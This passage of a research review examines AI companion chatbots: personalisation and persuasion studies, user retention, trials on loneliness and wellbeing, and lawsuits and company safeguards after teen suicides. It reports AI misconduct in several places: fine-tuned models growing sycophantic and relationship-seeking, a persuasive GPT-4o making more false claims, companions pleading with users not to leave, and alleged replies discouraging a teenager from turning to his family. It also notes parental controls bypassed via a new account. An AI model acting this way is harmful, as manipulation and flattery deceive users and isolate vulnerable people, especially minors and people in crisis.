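Memory changes only the model's prompt. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested in *PRISM-X* whether training the model on a person's preferences works better. They invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot replies two years earlier, and asked each of them to talk to four models without knowing which was which.

All four used small or medium-sized versions of Llama. One was the original 8-billion-parameter model, and another was that model trained on everyone's pooled ratings. A third had the same training plus a short code learned from the individual's own ratings. The fourth had a description of the person added to its prompt. The table compares each with the original model.

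| How the model had changed | Preference rating (0–100) | Willingness to pay per week |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on everyone's ratings | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| The same, plus the individual's own ratings | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Description of the person in the prompt | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

About three-quarters of the gain in ratings came from learning what people in general like. Adding the individual's preferences raised ratings by another 1.5 points and engagingness by 1.8. Putting descriptions in the prompt did worse than no personalisation, largely because it led to shorter replies, and people tended to prefer longer replies.

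The personalised model did have one advantage that bears more directly on engagement, as people wrote more to it than to the original model. They did not write more to the model trained on everyone's ratings. The sessions were short, but this suggests that individual training could affect people's behaviour more than their ratings indicate. Both trained models also became more sycophantic and relationship-seeking, and people rewarded them for it.

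### How personalisation compares with other changes in persuasion

A much larger study found a similarly small effect on persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had AI models try to change the views of 76,977 British adults on political issues. thezvi cited this experiment in his discussion of personalisation. The table shows how many percentage points various changes added to the average shift in opinion.

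| Change | Added persuasion |
|---|---|
| Personalising the arguments | +0.43 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | +1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | +2.29 |
| Using a reward model to choose replies (open models) | +2.32 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | +3.50 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size, so the researchers attribute the difference to post-training, the training that comes after a model has learned from a large body of text. OpenAI doesn't publish everything it changes between versions, so the exact cause is unknown. The newer version also made more false claims, and the share of its claims that were accurate fell by 12.5 percentage points.

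Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models information such as a person's initial opinion, their reasons for it and, in some versions, their age and politics. Personalising through prompts, further training or a reward model had similarly small effects, so a flaw in any one method is less likely to explain the result. But each chatbot could use this information in only one conversation, whereas a companion talks with the same person many times.

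Later research is mixed. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) compared appeals for charity donations. Personalised messages raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in the other, while messages personalised for the wrong kind of person did worse in both. This may help explain why memory had so little effect in the companion trials. If correct references please users but mistaken ones put them off, the two effects could roughly cancel out. The evidence is still thin, since *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that explicitly used personalisation.

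In both the political persuasion experiment and *PRISM-X*, improving the model for everyone achieved more than fitting it to one person.

### Who comes back after months

None of these experiments shows whether people would return by choice, but records from an older chatbot give some idea. Microsoft ran Zo, a chatbot with the persona of a 21-year-old woman, from 2016 to 2019. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (Brinkman and Grudin, 2024) studied the complete chat logs of 2,000 of its users. The 10% of users with the longest average sessions had fewer sessions than other users, and those with the most sessions had shorter ones.

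This could mean that long conversations tire people or exhaust what a chatbot has to offer. Brinkman and Grudin point to Zo's lack of memory. Someone who confided in it one day would find that it had forgotten everything the next.

But some of the pattern may come from how averages work. A person who has a single session of 80 exchanges has an average of 80, while someone with 30 sessions would have to average 80 across all of them to match it. The highest averages will therefore tend to belong to people with few sessions, even if long conversations don't discourage anyone from coming back.

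Other figures from the same study also suggest that longer sessions and more return visits can go together. People who treated Zo as a friend averaged 12.2 sessions of 22.8 exchanges each, compared with 4.0 sessions of 17.7 exchanges for those who came for general conversation. The small group who treated it as a girlfriend averaged 10.2 sessions of 40.4 exchanges each.

The best long-term figures for current companions come from *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and contacted them again about a year later. Of the 439 who answered, 108 had stopped using the app, so about 75% had stayed. That is probably too high, because people who had lost interest may also have ignored the survey. If everyone who didn't reply had left, the share would be 28%. The sample also excludes people who tried the app once and gave up before the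 study began.

Users who had made chatbots a larger part of their daily lives were more likely to stay. Using them mainly for companionship made no difference, and neither did sharing more personal information. This is some evidence against the idea that intimacy alone keeps people loyal, though few had left.

Most other retention data concern different products or very small samples. Lisa (2026), in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*, reports that the biggest AI providers keep fewer than half their subscribers for a year. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 22% of people assigned to a companion chatbot used it after the study ended, compared with 62% of those assigned to word games.

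### Four limits, and which ones could move

Several different limits could stop engagement from rising, and better models would not affect them all equally.

A companion's **knowledge of its user** is the limit most likely to change. Memory software is improving quickly, and a companion with a good memory may also learn about its user faster. In the trial by Akbulut and colleagues, the number of personal details in people's messages grew faster when the chatbot remembered them, though people didn't report being more open. But the trials give little reason to expect that more knowledge will raise engagement by much.

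**Noise in preferences** will be harder to reduce. In *PRISM-X*, people rated and ranked the same four conversations, and the one they rated highest was their first choice only 68.8% of the time. Their stated favourite matched the model they had paid most attention to or written most to in only 30% to 39% of cases, against 25% by chance. No model can reliably predict a choice that changes with how a researcher asks about it, which partly explains why Meta's reward models were often wrong. Optimising harder for a noisy score can backfire, as V12 showed.

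Some preferences are stable, however. When people saw what they had written two years earlier about how they wanted AI to behave, 92% still agreed with it. A companion can learn these broad preferences with more data, but further gains will probably be small after that, because what is left to learn is more like a person's changing mood.

**Habituation** limits how long a feature stays appealing. The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues is the strongest evidence for it, but not every measure declines over time. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial of sycophantic and neutral chatbots in which people felt increasingly understood, although the chatbots had no memory. Kirk and colleagues found the opposite, perhaps partly because they averaged personal and political conversations and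 also measured feelings of connection.

Better models could slow habituation by being less repetitive, and companies can add features when old ones lose their appeal. Apptopia (2026) reports that the share of Claude users who leave within 30 days fell from 55% to 46%, and attributes the drop to new features, though these were mostly for work. Kirk and colleagues found that ratings of helpfulness held up better than the appeal of warmth, so a companion that is useful as well as friendly may keep people longer.

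Better models can do least about the limits on users' time and effort. Active users of Character.AI already spend about two hours a day on it, and any further growth has to come out of time for sleep, work or other people. Effort may also limit persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues found that long conversations full of information were the most persuasive, but they note that few people may want to have them outside a paid study.

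Technology can reduce the effort of talking to a companion. Speaking is easier than typing, and when a companion writes first, the user doesn't have to think of something to say. The total time people worldwide spend on companion apps also more than doubled in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the research firm Sensor Tower cited by DatingNews. The figures don't separate time added by new users from longer use by existing ones. If most of the growth comes from new users, it could continue for years even if each person's use has stopped rising.

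## What companion use does to loneliness and wellbeing

Most people feel less lonely straight after talking to an AI companion. Trials lasting several weeks have mostly found no lasting change, and surveys have found lower wellbeing among people who use companions mainly for company. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers studied different people and measured loneliness at different times.

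### Relief after fifteen minutes

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) provides the main evidence for short-term relief. In one experiment, online workers spent 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to another worker, watching YouTube or doing nothing. They rated their loneliness from 0 to 100 just before and just after. One group talked to a chatbot that posed as a person, and the researchers kept only the 37% who believed it.

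| Activity | People | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Chatbot that people took for a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Another person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 (not significant) |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

De Freitas and colleagues conclude that only another person did as much good as the chatbot. But the groups were too small to show that the chatbot did more good than YouTube. Its lead was 3.7 points, with a margin of error of about 4.7, calculated from the paper's test results. The margin for comparing the chatbot with a person is about 6.6 points, so their effects could also differ considerably. The researchers excluded half of their 601 recruits for failing a comprehension check, though the results held when they included those people.

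A larger experiment gives clearer evidence that the chatbot's manner matters. In it, 1,381 people each used one of three versions of a GPT-4 chatbot for 15 minutes. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with a caring companion and by 2.1 points with an assistant instructed to be formal and unemotional. It didn't fall with a chatbot that would only help with grammar, arithmetic and converting units.

People also rated how much the chatbot made them feel heard. The companion scored 71 out of 100, the assistant 25 and the limited chatbot 12. In a statistical model, feeling heard explained more of the difference in loneliness than how well the chatbot conversed. But the researchers measured both loneliness and feeling heard after the chat, so people who had cheered up for some other reason may have rated the chatbot more kindly.

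In a third experiment, 314 people talked to a companion for 15 minutes each day for a week and rated their loneliness before and after, while 362 others only gave a daily rating. On average, the first group's loneliness fell from 36.6 to 30.7 points during a session, a small effect of 0.2 standard deviations. Their ratings after chatting were about 5.5 points lower than the comparison group's.

But people arrived at each session almost as lonely as they had been before the previous one. Loneliness fell gradually over the week, at the same rate in the group without a chatbot. In a later review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) describes the relief as "acute rather than durable".

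### Trials that lasted for weeks

To find out whether daily relief reduces loneliness over time, researchers have to measure loneliness separately from any particular chat. *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (University of British Columbia, 2026) describes how the university's psychologists did this with first-semester students. Every day for two weeks, each student texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with an AI designed as a supportive friend, or wrote a one-sentence diary entry.

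In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano compared Replika with word games such as Wordle. They also summarise two other trials. In one, researchers at MIT and OpenAI had people talk to ChatGPT by text or voice about personal or impersonal subjects. In the other, Chandra and colleagues encouraged people to have social and emotional conversations with a general chatbot, and compared them with people who used the internet and AI as usual.

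| Trial | People and length | Chatbot use | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBC | 296, two weeks | Daily chat | Texting a fellow student, or a diary | Loneliness fell only among those who texted a student |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 (155 finished), three weeks | At least 10 minutes a day | Word games | No significant difference in loneliness or social health |
| MIT and OpenAI | 981, four weeks | At least 5 minutes a day | Other topics and voices, but no group without AI | Slightly less loneliness and slightly less socialising over time |
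| Chandra and colleagues | 149, five weeks | At least 10 minutes a day | Usual internet and AI use | More attachment to the chatbot but not more dependency |

The trial with students is the most direct test of whether a companion can replace a person. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted another student. The chatbot improved people's mood more than the diary did, but it didn't reduce loneliness more than the diary. Students who texted a person were also the most likely to keep going after the trial.

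The chatbot had expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students were more likely to express empathy in return when talking to a person. The lead author, Ruo-Ning Li, suggests that people feel less lonely partly because they can care for someone else. The psychologist Nicholas Epley told Fortune (2026) that talking to a chatbot doesn't make people feel that someone knows them. This is compatible with the high scores for feeling heard, because Ruth can feel that Sam has listened to her tonight and still think that nobody knows what her week has been like.

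De Freitas objects that the students who texted each other had first met briefly in person, and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier sessions. A fellow student can also introduce someone to other people. Meeting in person may well have helped, but it can't explain why the chatbot did no better than a one-sentence diary. With only about a hundred people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a small benefit from the chatbot. Li (2025) calls the results "initial evidence" in *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*.

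The Replika trial was even smaller, with about 78 people in each group. It could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.45 standard deviations or larger, which is more than twice the drop in loneliness that De Freitas and colleagues measured after each daily chat. The trial so far rules out a large effect on loneliness, but not a modest increase or decrease.

After one week and again after two, Replika users did score higher than players of word games on wanting company, support or someone to talk to "right now", averaging about 1.9 on a five-point scale compared with 1.5. Guingrich and Graziano interpret this as a stronger desire to connect with other people, but it could equally mean that the chats left people wanting something they hadn't got. The difference had disappeared by the end of the third week.

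People who saw Replika as more humanlike reported that it had helped their relationships more, but their scores on a separate questionnaire about social health were no better than anyone else's. They may have noticed a benefit the questionnaire didn't capture, or they may have credited a chatbot they liked with changes it hadn't caused.

Replika didn't prove habit-forming either. Four weeks later, only 6 of the 65 people who had used it were still talking to it, while 26 of the 65 who had played word games were still playing. But the researchers had chosen the activity for them. Someone who downloads a companion after a divorce may form a much stronger habit than someone who does it for a study.

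The MIT and OpenAI trial is harder to interpret because everyone in it used ChatGPT, so the small fall in loneliness could have come from a change of season or the routine of taking part. People who spent longer with the chatbot were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more, but they chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, so loneliness may have led them to talk longer. These associations were also small, at 0.03 to 0.06.

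De Freitas cites a more encouraging trial, in which college students used a wellness-oriented companion for six weeks. They reported less loneliness, better wellbeing and a stronger connection to their university than a comparison group that received nothing, so some of the benefit may have come from expecting the app to help. Still, the result suggests that a companion's purpose matters. Making a general chatbot warmer had no detectable effect on social health in the trials by Kirk and colleagues.

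### Character.AI users, now and a year later

Surveys can reach people who chose to use a companion and have used one for months. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users and averaged their answers to six questions about life satisfaction, mood, loneliness, support and belonging into a wellbeing score from 1 to 7. People who used the app mainly for companionship scored about half a point lower than others who used it just as intensively.

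Heavy use wasn't associated with lower wellbeing in general. Zhang and colleagues measured intensity by combining the time people spent on chatbots and how far chatbots had become part of their routine. They measured disclosure by asking how willing people were to share personal things. The table shows how wellbeing differed when either measure was one standard deviation higher.

| One standard deviation more | People who came mainly for company | Everyone else |
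|---|---|---|
| Intensity of use | −0.01 points | +0.30 points |
| Willingness to disclose | −0.30 points | +0.08 points |

Both contrasts appeared when the researchers identified companionship by people's stated main purpose, but neither was significant when they used people's descriptions of their relationship with the chatbot instead.

People may have disclosed more because they already felt worse, as 61% of the most revealing conversations were about emotional distress. This could explain why disclosure went with lower wellbeing here, when opening up to another person usually goes with better wellbeing. Some of the gap between companionship users and others also reflects who seeks companionship. The gap was only 0.22 points in a model that accounted for people's number of close friends and relatives, but not for intensity.

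A survey taken at one moment can't show whether companionship or low wellbeing came first. Of the original 1,182 users, 439 completed the 12-month follow-up by Zhang and colleagues. Those who had been more engaged at the start did not have significantly lower wellbeing a year later, after the researchers controlled for earlier wellbeing and current use.

The paper's evidence of harm comes from indirect effects. People who were more engaged at the start tended to remain so, and those who were more engaged at the follow-up had lower wellbeing. They also spent less time with other people in person, which went with lower wellbeing too. To estimate an indirect effect, researchers multiply the links in the chain:

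effect through time with people = −0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

The link between intensity of use and time with people is −0.17, and the link between time with people and wellbeing is 0.14. Someone whose use was one standard deviation more intense would therefore have wellbeing about 0.02 standard deviations lower through spending less time with people, which is roughly 0.03 points on the seven-point scale. The indirect effects for companionship and disclosure were about the same size.

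Zhang and colleagues write that lower in-person contact "mainly explained" the link between use and wellbeing, but their figures don't support this. The part of the association not explained by time with people is −0.05 to −0.06, more than twice as large as the part that is, although it isn't statistically significant.

The follow-up can't establish cause either. The researchers asked about time with people only in the second survey, so they don't know whether anyone's social life had shrunk. Someone who moved to a new city might see fewer people, feel worse and talk to a chatbot more, without the chatbot causing any of it. In simulations that gave more weight to people's use at the start of the year, the association with later wellbeing weakened. This suggests that much of the association reflects how people were living at the time of the second survey.

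### Reddit posts before and after Replika

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looked for changes in what people wrote on Reddit. The study identified 3,451 Replika users and matched 1,984 of them with people whose earlier posting habits and writing were similar. It then compared both groups' posts from the year before and the year after each Replika user first posted in a forum about the app.

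The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts any change that happened in the comparison group as well:

estimated effect = (change among Replika users) − (change in the comparison group)

Software trained on mental health forums classified posts by whether they sounded lonely, depressed or suicidal. The table gives the estimates, which appear to be in percentage points. Each is the change among Replika users minus the change among others. For example, if the share of posts that sounded lonely rose from 2% to 3% among Replika users and from 2% to 2.4% among others, the estimate would be 0.6 percentage points.

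| Posts that sounded | Compared with users of other AI chatbots | Compared with users of voice assistants | Compared with people who didn't post about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.44 |
| Depressed | +1.28 | +1.83 | +1.67 |
| Suicidal | +1.39 | +0.95 | +0.61 |

All nine estimates point to more distress, and they agree across three comparison groups, so a chance result is unlikely. Yuan and colleagues report that loneliness rose by 63% to 106% relative to those groups. These percentages sound much larger because posts about loneliness are rare to begin with.

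The method accounts well for lasting differences between people, but it can't account for something that changes just as they take up Replika. In a post the researchers paraphrase, one user was losing friends, felt driven "a bit crazy" by loneliness and asked the forum whether Replika could help. The software would classify the post as lonely and count it as written after the user started using Replika, even though loneliness was the reason for starting.

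The forum may also encourage people to write about such feelings. Yuan and colleagues collected each person's entire posting history, so their analysis seems to include posts about Replika itself. Their data also cover early 2023, when Replika's removal of erotic role-play upset many users. The increase in distressed posts is probably real, but much of it may come from the circumstances that lead people to use a companion and join a forum about it.

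### How a companion could displace people

Displacement means that time with a companion replaces time with other people. Ruth loses no human contact if she talks to Sam instead of watching television, but if she talks to Sam instead of ringing Nell, both sisters lose a conversation. Zhang and colleagues point out that friends and relatives can lose company and support in this way, and a survey of users alone would not record that loss.

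Companions might displace the care users give other people, as well as the time they spend with them. De Freitas argues that people want to give care as well as receive it, and that companions exploit this when they claim to be hurt by a goodbye. A user might then neglect friends because the companion seems to need more looking after. De Freitas suggests testing this by checking whether feeling guilty or responsible towards a companion predicts withdrawal from people, even among users who get equal comfort from their companions.

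After the trial with students, Li proposed that a chatbot fails to reduce loneliness because its users can't give care back. De Freitas thinks some users feel that they can, and that this keeps them attached. Both explanations could be true of different people, since someone who sees a chatbot as a program has little reason to worry about its feelings.

Companions could also lead people back to human company by letting them practise difficult conversations or building their confidence. Participants in the trial by Chandra and colleagues increasingly said they liked spending time with other people. Yuan and colleagues interviewed 18 companion users and heard about both greater social confidence and withdrawal from other people.

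The trials provide little evidence on whether companions displace time with other people, because most people can fit ten minutes of chat into a day without giving up anything important. The 12-month follow-up covers heavier use but doesn't track changes in social contact. To measure displacement properly, researchers would need to ask people how much time they spend with others, once before they start using a companion and then every few weeks.

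### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from when researchers ask about loneliness. Suppose Ruth's loneliness score is 37 every evening before she talks to Sam and 31 afterwards, but the effect wears off by morning. A researcher who compares those two scores would find a six-point benefit every day for a year, while one who asks her on Sunday mornings would find no change. Both would be right. Temporary relief can still be worthwhile, but it should not be mistaken for a lasting reduction in loneliness.

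The choice of comparison matters as much. In the 15-minute experiment, sitting alone with nothing to do made people lonelier, so almost any activity would have looked good by comparison. A diary and word games are harder to beat, and another person is harder still. The same chatbot could therefore look helpful in one trial, useless in another and inferior in a third. For someone deciding whether to spend an evening with a chatbot, the relevant comparison is whatever they would otherwise do.

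The largest problem with surveys is that people choose whether to use a companion. Imagine 1,000 adults, 200 of whom are lonely, and a companion that has no effect on loneliness. If 20% of the lonely adults and 5% of the others use it, it will have 80 users, half of them lonely. Of the 920 non-users, 17% are lonely. A survey would still find users nearly three times as likely to be lonely as non-users.

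Random assignment solves that problem, but some participants may have no interest in a companion. Someone who thinks chatbots are silly will probably benefit less from one than someone who sought it out, and may also be less likely to become dependent on it.

Dropout can bias the results in either direction. In the week-long experiment, 23% of participants with a chatbot left before the end, compared with 14% of the others. If those who left were the ones the chatbot didn't help, the results would overstate its benefit. However, the results held when the researchers included the dropouts.

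At the 12-month follow-up, 63% of participants didn't return, many because they had left the website where the researchers recruited them. Intensive users and people with higher wellbeing were less likely to return. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second, but this difference doesn't show that people became less satisfied, because many of the happier participants didn't take the second survey. Zhang and colleagues corrected for the differences they could measure, but no correction can show what happened to the people who didn't return.

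Averages can also hide a small group that does badly. Suppose 5% of users become lonelier by half a standard deviation, a medium-sized harm, while the other 95% become less lonely by 0.03 standard deviations. The average change is then almost zero, so a trial would show no effect despite the harm to one user in 20.

This possibility is especially important because the trials required so little use. Most set a daily minimum of 5 to 15 minutes, whereas Character.AI's active users average about two hours a day. Even the survey samples included few very heavy users. Typical use was around half an hour a day when Zhang and colleagues first contacted people for the follow-up.

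Some researchers think companions have opposite effects on different people. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), a study of 30 people in romantic relationships with AI, proposes that a companion intensifies whatever emotional state its user is already in. This would explain why one person describes a companion as a lifeline and another as a trap. But the evidence comes from interviews with people who had chosen an AI partner, so it can't show how they would have felt without one. Sahandi and Banks also cite research in which the effects varied with age, patterns of use and attachment style (how secure someone tends to feel in close relationships).

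### The case for companions for isolated people

The case for AI companions is strongest for people who have nobody else to talk to. A widower who can't easily leave home may have no fellow student to text, so the comparison with a human stranger doesn't apply to him. His alternative may be an evening alone, and sitting alone was the only activity in the 15-minute experiment that increased loneliness. A companion is available at any hour, costs little and doesn't require finding a volunteer in a remote area.

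Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author of the trial with students, partly accepts this argument. She told UBC that students have many opportunities to socialise, so companions could be more valuable to isolated people such as elderly adults. App store reviews also suggest that lonely people appreciate companions. De Freitas and colleagues found that 19.5% of Replika's reviews mentioned loneliness, and that these averaged 4.73 stars, compared with 3.96 for the others. But people who found no relief may have deleted the app without writing a review.

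There is only limited evidence that isolated people benefit more from AI companions. In the Replika trial, Guingrich and Graziano identified 31 participants as more vulnerable because of loneliness, low self-esteem or mental health problems. These participants reported no more effect on their relationships, good or bad, than the other 47 did. With groups that small, only a very large difference would have shown up.

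The 2025 survey of Character.AI users offers a larger test. If companions made up for missing friends, having few close friends and relatives should matter less to the wellbeing of people who used the app for company. Zhang and colleagues found that a social network one standard deviation smaller went with wellbeing 0.49 points lower, and that companionship use didn't significantly change that figure. Their margin of error still allows companionship use to make up for up to about 0.14 of those points, or a little over a quarter, which would be a worthwhile benefit but far from a replacement for friends.

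Isolated people may also face greater risks. De Freitas suggests that elderly people who have lost relatives or pets could be especially responsive to a companion that seems to need them. People with the most to gain from company may therefore also find it hardest to leave when a companion pleads with them to stay.

None of these trials recruited people because they were isolated, so whether companions help isolated people remains largely untested. A good trial would enrol housebound or recently bereaved adults and randomly assign them to a companion, regular phone calls from a trained person, or their usual care. The calls would be a demanding but realistic comparison because a study that De Freitas and colleagues cite found that four weeks of short, empathetic calls reduced loneliness. Researchers should run the trial for at least six months and measure loneliness when participants haven't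 just talked to anyone. They should also count visits and calls with friends and family, because a companion that eased loneliness while those contacts declined could leave someone worse off if the app shut down.

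## Harm to minors and people in crisis, and the rules that followed

Lawsuits over deaths have probably done more than any study to change how companies run AI companions. Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* sets out the four arguments plaintiffs mostly rely on: the chatbot's design made it dangerous, the company failed to warn people, it released the product without adequate safety checks, and it advertised the product as safer than it was. None of the three cases below has reached a verdict, so the plaintiffs' accounts remain allegations.

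### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, its two founders and Google in a federal court in Florida. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide at 14. She alleged that his death resulted from long, intimate conversations with the app's characters (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Google had recently rehired the founders in a $2.7 billion deal.

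Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protected what its chatbots wrote. In May 2025 the judge let most of the claims proceed. She was not prepared to treat the chatbots' output as protected speech at that stage. She also ruled that the app could count as a product under product liability law (George Mason University, *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability*, 2026). According to eDiscovery Today (2026), the ruling depended on Garcia's claims being about the chatbot's design.

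The ruling only allowed Garcia to try to prove her case. The parties settled before she had to, so no jury has decided whether the app contributed to Sewell's death. Dupré dates the settlement to 2025, and court filings made it public in January 2026.

Character.AI's bankruptcy makes a later verdict against the company less likely, because a bankruptcy filing normally pauses most lawsuits. Anyone with an unsettled claim also has to compete with the company's other creditors for whatever the sale brings in.

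### Raine v. OpenAI and the coordinated cases

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had acted as a "suicide coach". They say that he first used it for schoolwork and later confided in it, and that its replies discouraged him from turning to his family.

OpenAI denied in a November 2025 court filing that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. In its defence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts going back several years before he first used it.

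Both sides rely on the same chat history. ChatGPT may have referred him to help over 100 times and also written other replies that made his situation worse. The number of referrals doesn't settle the matter, because a referral has little value if the next reply continues as before.

On 3 February 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered that the case go forward together with 11 other suits against OpenAI (Superior Court of California, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). Under this coordination, one judge manages trial preparations, but each family keeps its own claim. OpenAI supported the request to coordinate, while Adam's father and one other plaintiff opposed it. The order also paused all 12 cases until a trial judge took over.

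By 1 December 2026 the group had grown to 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that the courts still hadn't decided whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible.

In a memorandum asking for coordination, lawyers for several of the families blamed psychological dependency on the product's design. They listed a memory that "stockpiled intimate personal details", humanlike displays of empathy, sycophancy, a tendency to prolong conversations and round-the-clock availability. Experiments support part of this theory, since a stored profile made several models more agreeable. But in the trials described earlier, memory did not make people feel closer to a chatbot or damage their emotional health on average. The plaintiffs will need evidence of how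 these features affected particular people, most likely from the chat logs.

### Eight states against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages. Florida had sued OpenAI in June.

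The states' main charge against OpenAI is that it told the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They say ChatGPT has encouraged delusions, given dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They cite its sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI set out to increase engagement and build dependency. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from sharing personal matters with their parents, friends or the authorities (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

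OpenAI says it has built protections for teenagers that many other AI products lack, and that it wants rules for the whole industry. It told Levy that nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average. These figures don't directly address the allegations, because a teenager can use ChatGPT for homework and also confide in it, and the average can be low even if a small number spend hours on it every night.

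The courts have not yet made any findings. The states suing OpenAI want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026).

The states may have an easier task than the families, who have to connect ChatGPT to one person's death. Consumer protection law generally penalises misleading claims about a product, so a state that can show OpenAI promised more safety than it knew it could deliver may not have to prove that the chatbot caused any death.

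### What OpenAI's crisis figures can show

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so each figure represents about 1.2 million people a week. The two groups may overlap.

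These estimates come from software that looks for rare events, so small errors could change them considerably. OpenAI warned that the numbers might change as its methods improved.

The figures can show how many people a safeguard might reach, but not whether ChatGPT's users are at unusual risk. Over a year, the share of users showing signs of suicidal planning would still be 0.15% if they were the same people every week, but 7.8% if they were different people every week. In a US government survey for 2023, about 1.4% of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year. That lies between the two extremes, so the risk among ChatGPT's users could be lower than, equal to or higher than other people's.

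The figures are even less useful for judging cause. About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, roughly 70,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users would die by suicide each year even if it had no effect. If ChatGPT raised or lowered the risk by 1%, there would be about 700 more or fewer deaths a year, but neither change would be visible in a weekly percentage of worrying conversations.

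Emotional attachment is just as hard to interpret, since it could be either a cause or a result of isolation.

OpenAI could learn more by introducing a new safeguard for randomly chosen groups at different times and comparing how many people in each later showed signs of crisis. It would still need to follow up with people outside the app, with their consent, because someone who stops writing about suicide may have recovered or may have stopped telling ChatGPT.

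### What companies have changed

Character.AI made the most drastic change. In October 2025 it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat with its characters by 25 November. Until then it limited their chats to two hours a day, and after that it offered them other features, such as interactive stories. To identify users under 18, it combined its own age-estimation software with checks by an outside company.

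OpenAI kept teenagers on ChatGPT but added restrictions. It announced new teen safety features within days of the Raine lawsuit, as Semafor's *Uncommon bonds* reported. Parents who link their account to their child's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, switch off its memory and receive an alert if the system detects acute distress. In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating users' ages from their behaviour and account details. Adults mistaken for teenagers can correct the error by submitting a selfie or an identity document. In August 2026 the company gathered its protections into a version called ChatGPT for Teens, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a republished article from the Platformer newsletter.

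Meta came under pressure after Reuters reported on an internal document about what its chatbots could say to children. Meta told Semafor that its policies prohibit sexualised role-play between adults and minors, and blamed the report on "erroneous and inconsistent" notes in the document. In January 2026, Meta paused teenagers' access to its AI characters while it worked on parental controls.

Evidence on whether these measures work is limited, and much of it comes from the companies. In October 2025, OpenAI tested an updated GPT-5 on difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, and judged that 91% of its replies met the company's standard, compared with 77% for the previous version. For emotional reliance, the figure rose from 50% to 97%. OpenAI had consulted more than 170 clinicians, but when clinicians rated the same replies, they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.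 A score of 97% therefore means that the model closely follows OpenAI's written standard, which many clinicians might apply differently. The test also did not measure what happened to the people who received the replies.

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable as conversations grew longer. This fits the later finding that GPT-5.4 showed more delusional behaviour when its prompt contained more of the earlier conversation.

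Parental controls have a simpler weakness, which is that a teenager may be able to avoid them by logging out and creating another account. Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at *The Washington Post*, got around ChatGPT's controls this way in minutes when he tested them soon after their launch. Age estimation could partly fix this if it recognised that the new account belonged to a teenager. The eight states also allege that some of OpenAI's guardrails are easy to get around.

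A company could easily evaluate break reminders with an A/B test. OpenAI listed them among its protections in its reply to the states, but gave no figures for their effect.

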